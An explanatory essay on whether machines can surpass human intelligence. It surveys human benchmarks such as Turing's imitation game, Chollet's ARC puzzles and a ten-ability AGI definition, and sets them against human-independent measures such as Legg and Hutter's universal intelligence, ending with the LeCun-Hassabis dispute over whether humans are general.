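# Whether AI can surpass human intelligence, and the assumption that humans set the standard

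## What it means for a machine to surpass human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. The question of whether such machines could become more intelligent than people is nearly as old as the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) credits an early version of the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than we can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

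Many people doubt that a machine can surpass human intelligence. Some base their doubts on arguments about what computers can compute or where a machine's knowledge comes from. Others assume, often without saying so, that human intelligence is the standard for all intelligence or its upper limit. The general name for this outlook is anthropocentrism, which means treating humans as the centre or the standard by which to judge other things. Doubters and believers also tend to mean different things by "surpass", which accounts for a fair part of their disagreement.

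### One task, most tasks, nearly everything

The weakest claim is that a machine has narrow superiority, meaning that it does better than humans at a single task or in a single field. A pocket calculator divides long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody considers it a rival because it can only do arithmetic. Animals have narrow superiority over us too. *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* (Holm and Banerjee, 2024) points out that dogs process smells and sounds far better than we do, and that we still rank ourselves above them because we have defined intelligence by the tasks we care about.

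Chess is a more instructive case than arithmetic, since informed people once expected it to settle the larger question. Bostrom quotes experts of the late 1950s who thought that a successful chess machine would penetrate to "the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was plausible because a human grandmaster learns abstract concepts, plans flexibly and thinks about what the opponent is thinking, and a machine at that level would presumably have to do the same. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using only a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors. It could do nothing but play chess, so it lacked general intelligence, which is the ability to handle and learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

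Machines have been better than humans at some tasks for decades. Calculators are better at arithmetic, for example, but that doesn't suggest that machines will surpass us at everything.

A stronger claim is that machines will outperform people at most tasks. A version of it appears in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes this among several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The words "most" and "economically valuable" limit the definition considerably. A machine could meet it and still be worse than a ten-year-old at things that nobody pays for.

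*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tries to make the difference between narrow and general systems explicit by grading performance and breadth separately. A program can therefore rank very high for performance in its one field and still count as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the two categories "narrow" and "general" too few, because breadth comes in degrees. They propose five levels of breadth.

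The strongest claim concerns superintelligence, which Bostrom (2014) defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to us. An older definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), requires the machine to outperform the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explained in a lecture that such a definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed us in narrow ones "from arithmetic to chess". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

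Genewein and colleagues expect that the first machine to match an ordinary person across most cognitive tasks will be superhuman at many of them, since current systems already are. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a machine performs like an expert in a broad range of fields but surpasses the experts in none. No human has ever done this, so one could reasonably call the machine a kind of superintelligence, though most writers mean more by the word.

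### Which humans

Whether a machine surpasses human intelligence depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. For example, Bostrom reports that a program named Proverb outperformed the average crossword-solver in 1999, and that another, Dr. Fill, scored in the top quarter against human contestants at the 2012 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. The 2012 version of Dr. Fill was therefore much better than an average adult and good but beatable among enthusiasts, and it would presumably have lost to the tournament's best solvers working as a team with dictionaries and a search engine.

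Researchers compare AI with different groups of people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. The people and the machine take the same tests under the same conditions, with the same access to outside tools. The researchers then calculate what share of the people the machine outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues use "skilled adults". On their scale, as described in *Defining AI Agents*, a system is Competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone.

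The word "skilled" makes the standard much harder to meet. Most adults cannot translate Finnish, so a mediocre translation program outperforms the median adult but may still be worse than the median translator. The two standards are easy to confuse. Genewein and colleagues describe their AGI as a system at the level of the median human, but equate it with the Competent level, which refers to the median *skilled* adult.

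A machine could beat every individual and still fall short of what people can do together. No one person could design and build an airliner, but thousands of people with computers, wind tunnels and a century of written engineering knowledge do it routinely. In 1998 Bostrom declined to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But a group can still serve as a standard of comparison, and Genewein and colleagues use one. By their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, working on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. Their AGI would match or beat about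 half of all people on most cognitive tasks but could not compete with an aerospace company.

The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without a cut-off the human standard would keep rising, and humans could always match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, on which a machine counts as superintelligent when it does as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They keep the 2010 version, partly because people might amplify their own abilities with AI for a long time before they had nothing left to add.

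Tools also complicate the comparison on the machine's side, because developers often give an AI system a search engine, a calculator or other programs to use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but concede that this is awkward because it resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Readers can learn very little from a headline about superhuman AI unless they know who the humans were and what resources each side had.

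### Standard, limit and model

Humans play several parts in arguments about machine intelligence, and people slide between them without noticing.

- Humans can be the **standard**, the yardstick by which we express how well a machine does. The usual name for this is the human benchmark.
- Humans can be the **limit**. On this view, the human ceiling, no machine can be more intelligent than humans are.
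- Humans can be the **model**, so that anything intelligent must resemble us in the way it thinks or learns, or perhaps in having a body.

Horses once served as the standard for engines. In the 1780s James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to businesses that relied on horses, so he rated each engine by the number of horses it could replace. He set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, or about 746 watts. Drivers still describe car engines in horsepower, and an ordinary family car has more than a hundred. People understand that measuring an engine against a horse doesn't limit it to a horse's strength or require it to resemble a horse.

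The comparison with horsepower is limited because engineers can define power without mentioning horses, whereas researchers disagree over whether intelligence can be measured independently of humans, or whether it is a single quantity at all. Horsepower is therefore not evidence that machines will surpass us. It shows only that accepting humans as the standard for intelligence does not imply that humans are its upper limit, or that intelligent things must be like us.

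Burnell and colleagues distinguish fairly well between using humans as a measure for machines and treating them as a model or a limit. They compare what machines and people can do but leave open how a system does it, and they think AI systems will likely have cognitive processes that humans lack. They also allow for machines that surpass people, since one hypothetical system in their paper outperforms the best of the human sample on all ten faculties.

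*A Definition of AGI* relies more heavily on humans as the model, because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. It tests whether a machine has the specific underlying abilities that psychologists find in people, since a machine might pass broader tests by "compensatory strategies". A sceptic can fairly ask why a strategy that works should count against the machine. It may be that such strategies tend to fail on unfamiliar tasks, but that is an empirical question and does not depend on whether the machine resembles a human. The paper's scale also stops at 100 per cent, the score that signifies AGI, so it cannot show whether a machine goes further. This limit of the scale does not imply that machines cannot surpass humans.

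Some tasks limit how well anyone can do them. At tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or as good as possible in every cognitive domain. The idea that human intelligence is a ceiling is much bolder, because it implies that no machine will surpass us even at tasks where much better performance is possible. Bostrom expects machines to surpass us, and compares human-level intelligence to a railway station that the train will probably pass without stopping.

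### How present systems learn

Two training methods matter for several of the arguments about whether machines can pass us.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it text, mostly written by people, and have it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which includes answering questions and writing computer code.

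Reinforcement learning needs no human example to copy. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bostrom notes that Gerry Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used this method to reach championship level at backgammon in 1992, improving through games against itself. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

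### Consciousness and moral worth

Whether a machine is intelligent, whether it is conscious and whether it matters morally are different questions. Intelligence concerns what a system can do and learn to do. Consciousness concerns whether the system has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Moral worth concerns whether we owe it anything for its own sake. For example, a newborn baby matters far more morally than a chess program, even though the program is far better at chess.

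Writers on advanced AI mostly treat ability and experience as separate questions. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences, and according to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues hold that AGI need not be conscious or sentient. Some philosophers reply that real thinking requires consciousness. Even if they are right, one could still ask whether a machine without experiences solves more problems than we do and learns to solve new ones faster. The claim that machines will surpass human intelligence is about that kind of ability, so it could be true even if the machines have no experiences.

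## The case for human intelligence as the benchmark

Researchers measure machines against people because measuring intelligence requires first deciding which problems count, and the problems we understand best are our own. Humans are also the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and psychologists have been testing us for more than a century. Researchers who use this benchmark do not usually think that people are the best possible thinkers.

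### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Human performance therefore sets the standard, because the machine has to fool the interrogator only about as often as a man does. Later in his paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man, so that the interrogator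 has to tell a machine from a human being. This version is closer to the "Turing test" most people know.

In Turing's test, the interrogator and the machine exchange typed messages, so the machine isn't penalized for not looking or sounding like a person. The interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and a chess problem, so a machine that could only play chess would soon struggle.

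Another sample question is to add 34957 and 70764. The reply, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that replied instantly and correctly would be easy to identify. He acknowledged that a man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what humans do. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said we needn't worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway.

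That answer works for machines that pass, but it does not let us conclude anything about a machine that fails, which might be unintelligent or merely unlike us. The game also cannot reward a machine for being better than a person, since a machine far beyond us would have to hide that fact to win. This did not matter for Turing's purpose, which was to find out whether a machine could think at all.

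### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objected that Turing's game relies on human judges who have no clear definition of what they are looking for. He wanted a definition precise enough to build a test on, and he thought most of his colleagues were measuring the wrong thing.

Contests between people and machines at games measure skill. When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer that the person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can write their own knowledge of the game into the program or give it far more practice than any person could have. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but only in a restricted version of the game with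 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. For any one task, his formula has roughly this form:

**skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

*Priors* are the useful information about the task that the system has before it starts, and *experience* is the useful new information it receives while it practises. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the information in a solution. He measures that information by the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. *Generalisation difficulty* is greater when the system must handle situations that differ from those it practised on. A system's intelligence is its average result over a range of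 tasks, weighted towards the tasks we value more.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game, and each starts with 0.1 of the information in a solution. If one needs another 0.3 from practice and the other needs 0.7, their totals are 0.4 and 0.8. Other things being equal, the first system counts as twice as intelligent on that game. In practice nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way to score machines.

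The average depends on which tasks go into it. Chollet appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. A method does well on some problems by making assumptions that hurt it on others. The problems that arise in our universe are a much smaller set, but Chollet thinks human intelligence is good at only some of them. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. We are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and more or less helpless in four.

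He compares the generality of human minds to physical fitness and thinks it is limited in the same way. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and, remarkably, can also climb Everest and play basketball, but even the fittest person alive would die quickly on Venus.

Any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks. Chollet argues that the range relevant to humans is the only one we can meaningfully assess at present, and concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He disagrees with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who want to measure every kind of intelligence on a single absolute scale.

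The No Free Lunch theorem gives good support to the claim that we must choose some range of tasks, but not to the choice of the human range. Chollet bases that choice on a practical judgement about what we can assess "at this time", so somebody who found a good way to assess other ranges could reject it and still accept everything else he says. His conclusion is also compatible with machines surpassing us. He allows that very different intelligences could exist and have value, and sees no prior reason to think human efficiency is an upper bound. A system that learned our tasks more efficiently than we do, or handled a broader range of them, would in his words have intelligence "beyond that of humans".

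### The ARC puzzles

Chollet put the definition into practice with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows, on average, just over three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new grid and has to construct its partner, choosing the grid's size and the colour of every cell. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to continue a diagonal line across the grid so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker gets three attempts, and only an exactly correct grid counts.

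Each feature of the design corresponds to part of the formula:

- To control for priors, the puzzles use no words or real-world facts. They rely on knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with or nearly so, such as that objects persist when something covers them, how to count small numbers, and what it means for one shape to be inside another.
- To control for experience, every test-taker sees the same few examples, and most of the puzzles are handmade, so developers cannot generate endless practice material.
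- To make generalisation difficult, the puzzles in the test differ from those that developers can train on. Chollet kept 200 of them private, so that a programmer could not solve them in advance and give the machine the answers.

In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in human intelligence tests, but its programmer had worked out the method himself and written it into the code. Chollet thinks the intelligence in such cases belongs to the programmer.

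He acknowledged that he had no measure of how difficult the generalisation required by ARC was, and no evidence that success at the puzzles predicts success at anything else. He also worried that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough for some unintelligent shortcut to solve them. ARC has since had several versions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the system has to explore an unfamiliar environment over many steps, which lets researchers study its mistakes as well as its score. For example, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, went through 160 recordings for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to find where the models had formed a wrong theory of the environment or abandoned a correct one.

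### A well-educated adult on ten abilities

Chollet built a new test because he thought developers could game the existing ones. Another approach is to start from the tests psychologists already use on people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers' debate about general intelligence has drawn little on the psychological literature on testing, even though that literature contains a definition of the term.

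*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each a maximum of 10 points, and sets 100 as the score of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. The results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), were as follows.

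| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero scores for storing memories are the most striking result. The tests include recalling an address that somebody mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a new standard discussed earlier in the week. Developers work around the weakness by giving a model long documents to consult, but Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that this is inefficient and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90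 and still be severely impaired if the missing 10 points were all for storing memories.

In August 2026 the official website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table does not show how the best systems of late 2026 would score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected that mostly ordinary research and engineering would close the gap. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

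*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses rival definitions of AGI and rates this definition highly because it is based on established tests and specifies exactly which humans it refers to. The paper finds it ambiguous on one important point, whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

Chollet would have a more basic objection, because he wants tests to measure how efficiently a system learns and to leave out products of learning such as reading and writing. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, while retaining new information accounts for none. Two researchers could therefore both use humans as the benchmark and still disagree a good deal about how close a machine has come.

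### Measuring actual people

A human benchmark also requires data on how humans respond, which test designers often fail to collect. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines nine widely used tests of social, moral and common-sense reasoning, in which each question has one official answer. The researchers sampled 30 questions from each test and put them to 117 people, who answered on a sliding scale and rated their confidence.

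On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 88 per cent on simple ethical questions but was only 45 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, on a test of whether a remark is supportive. The official answer classed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most participants considered it fairly supportive, so a machine that agreed with them would have been marked wrong.

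Ying and colleagues want test designers to collect answers from reasonably large samples of people and to keep the disagreements instead of reducing them to one correct answer. This matters most for questions with no objectively correct answer, such as those about humour or manners. Their advice is for testing whether a machine is *human-like*, meaning that it shows patterns of judgement, doubt and error similar to ours. A *human-level* machine gets as many answers right as we do, but may work in a completely different way. The researchers exempt tests in fields such as theorem proving, where the aim is to do better than people and copying our mistakes could be counterproductive.

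Having little data from people can weaken a test of ability. In 2019, Chollet concluded that people could solve every ARC puzzle because at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but it is very weak evidence of how an average adult would do, and Chollet hoped to collect more data.

### Tests that stop at 100 per cent

Suppose a teacher gives a class a spelling test of twenty common words. The best speller in the class gets all twenty right, and so would a lexicographer who can spell thousands of words the child has never seen. The test cannot distinguish between them because it has no harder words.

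ARC has the same limitation. It contains only puzzles that people can solve, so a machine that solved all of them would score 100 per cent whether it was about as good as Chollet's three testers or far better. *A Definition of AGI* already gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so a later system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10 points. The test designers set both maximum scores by choosing the questions, so neither is evidence of a limit on machines.

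Chess ratings have no such maximum. A player's rating depends on results against other rated players, and under the usual formula somebody rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91 per cent of the points. Suppose that the human champion is rated 2,800. A program that takes 91 per cent of the points against the champion deserves about 3,200. A second program that does equally well against the first deserves about 3,600, although no human could give either of them a serious game. The scale began with people and continues past them without any adjustment. (Chess itself may still impose a limit, as tic-tac-toe does.)

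A chess rating covers only one game, so on Chollet's account it measures skill and is little evidence of intelligence. But scales for broader ability can be open-ended too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index that has no maximum score. On one version of the index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) scored about 146 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored about 155.

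Chollet's formula has no human maximum, since a system that needs less experience than we do gets a higher value. He also suggested a version of ARC in which the test-taker would keep asking for new examples of a puzzle and receiving corrections until it could solve the puzzle reliably. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. A machine that needed less feedback than the quickest person would score higher, on puzzles that people had designed and could solve.

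People can also set problems that they cannot solve themselves, as long as they can check the answers. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is much harder, but checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication. An examiner could start with numbers that a schoolchild can factor and keep adding digits well past the point where the best human mathematicians fail.

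## The case for a measure that does not start from humans

Chollet thinks that somebody has to choose which problems count towards intelligence, and that for now we should choose human ones. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this choice by counting every problem a computer could set.

They wanted a scale without people on it partly because an IQ score only ranks someone within a population. The population of machines changes every year, and some machines perform many orders of magnitude better than others, so a score relative to the average machine would soon be out of date. They also doubted that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014), by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines, written by two researchers in 2003, that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close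 to the human average of 100. The researchers had built it to handle kinds of question they had already seen, and stressed that it was not intelligent. As with Chollet's example of chess, a good score is evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a program like this one.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a maze or a game of chess, and it supplies observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason psychologists use them to test animals, which can't read instructions. The agent has to work out for itself what earns a reward.

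Their formula turns this into a number:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

- **π** is the agent.
- **μ** is one environment. The sum covers all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward on offer is limited.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits (ones and zeros) of the shortest program that describes it.
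- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- **Σ** means that we add up the results for all the environments, and **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Complexity here is different from size. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself.

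Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone taking an IQ test might have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but a complicated formula produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents should reason in this way, and agents that do score higher under their weighting.

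Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well at chess and badly at everything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

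Legg and Hutter do not know how high a human would score. People would do well in very simple environments, but Legg and Hutter speculate that our score might not be high compared with those of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our senses. The scale therefore does not use humans as its standard, and a program could score above them.

They also disagree with Chollet about efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wouldn't consider it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But how quickly an agent learns from experience does affect its score, since a slow learner misses rewards.

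### A worked example

Imagine that there are only three environments, and that a human and a machine earn the following rewards in them.

| Environment | K | Weight | Human's reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The human's score is 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.331. The machine's is 0.7/4 + 0.9/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.319. The human scores higher despite doing worse in two of the three environments, because A has eight times the weight of C.

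However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one instruction in a language that has a command for sorting and many lines in a language that doesn't. Suppose we describe the same three environments in another language, and the shortest programs now have lengths of 3, 2 and 4. The weights become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/16. The human now scores 0.325 and the machine 0.375, so the machine is ahead, even though every reward is the same as before.

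### The choice of language

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that a program in one language will run in another if we add a translator in front of it, so changing the language can lengthen the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But a translator of only 20 bits could still change a weight by a factor of about a million, and in the worked example a change of one bit per environment reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, though they admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

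Eight years later, Hutter himself helped to show how serious the problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward for ever and another leads to none. A perverse choice of language can give this one environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent that starts with the right action then scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores less than 0.001, whatever else either can do. Using similarly constructed languages, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score almost zero, and that any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can come as close as you like to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

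A defender could reply that nobody would use such a strange language, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural. "Natural" is hard to define, though. One researcher tried to rank languages by how easily each can simulate the others, but the calculation does not converge. Another proposal allows only languages that translate easily to and from a standard language, but someone still has to choose that standard.

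Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. We therefore can't use this comparison to rank agents by intelligence without weighting the environments. This is good evidence for Chollet's view that we have to decide which problems matter more.

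Other critics object to giving simple environments more weight at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, which in most programming languages is too short to describe the rules of chess. The problems we find interesting therefore hardly affect the score, even though the measure covers every computable problem in principle.

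### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even if everybody agreed on a programming language, nobody could calculate an agent's exact score. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method can find the shortest program for each. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those would still be running, and no method can determine in every case whether a running program will eventually stop.

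Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their measure to the mathematical definition of randomness. A random sequence has no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so people run a limited set of statistical tests. But if we *defined* a random sequence as one that passes those tests, somebody could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. It is better to have a clean definition and accept that our tests only approximate it.

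I think that is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it means that we cannot currently use universal intelligence to judge whether any real machine has surpassed us. Researchers can estimate the score by testing an agent in a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

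### Universal psychometrics

Hernández-Orallo has made the most sustained attempt at a usable measure that does not start from humans. Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities, usually in people. *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) defines universal psychometrics as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, whether human, animal or machine. Ideally, a single test would suit every subject, fast or slow, and the examiner could stop it at any time.

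In the C-test, an early test of his, the test-taker has to give the next letter in a series. After *a, d, g, j* the answer is *m*. A harder series is *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, where the answer is *g* because two patterns alternate, one moving backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forwards two letters at a time. A question's difficulty is based on the complexity of its pattern, which is 9 for the first series and 12 for the second. It therefore doesn't depend on who is taking the test, unlike in an ordinary IQ test, where a question counts as difficult if few people get it right. Legg and Hutter report that the results for people were reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only has to predict what comes next and never has to act.

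Later prototypes did require the test-taker to act. In the master's thesis *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same tests to people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program, to find out whether both belonged on one scale. The thesis proposes several improvements to the tests, including matching their complexity better to the test-taker and adding social behaviour.

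Among other things, the researchers checked whether the gap between the people and the program matched the gap in intelligence they expected. This is a sensible way to check a new test, but it brings human judgement back in. If a simple program had outscored the people by a wide margin, the researchers would have had to decide whether they had learned something surprising about people or their test was bad, and most of us would suspect the test.

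Human choices also affect how a test presents its problems. *AI Evaluation* notes that a dolphin and a bonobo may need very different interfaces for the same test. The C-test is much easier for someone who knows the alphabet. Universal psychometrics can reduce the advantage people get from tests designed for humans, but it has not produced a scale that shows whether a machine is more intelligent than humans.

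### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence assume that people have general intelligence. In December 2025 two of the best-known figures in AI argued publicly about whether we do. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, according to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and our impression that it is general is "simply an illusion".

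LeCun's main example is chess, at which he says we "suck". Playing well requires looking through a very large number of possible continuations, and we have neither the speed nor the memory for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people. It isn't very difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. The paper also argues that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. We evolved to be good at the things that kept us alive, and then we defined "general" as being good at those things.

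Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he thinks that brains, like the large models behind current AI products, are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. Such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thinks LeCun drew the wrong lesson from chess. Hassabis finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

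Goldfeder and colleagues answer that our time, memory and attention are limited, so we can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, we can infer little from that about what a real person can do.

Hassabis is right about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun is right about what it can learn with the resources it has. LeCun's question is more useful for comparing people with machines. With unlimited time and memory, even a cheap laptop could run any program, including any learning program, so generality in Hassabis's sense would not distinguish people from laptops.

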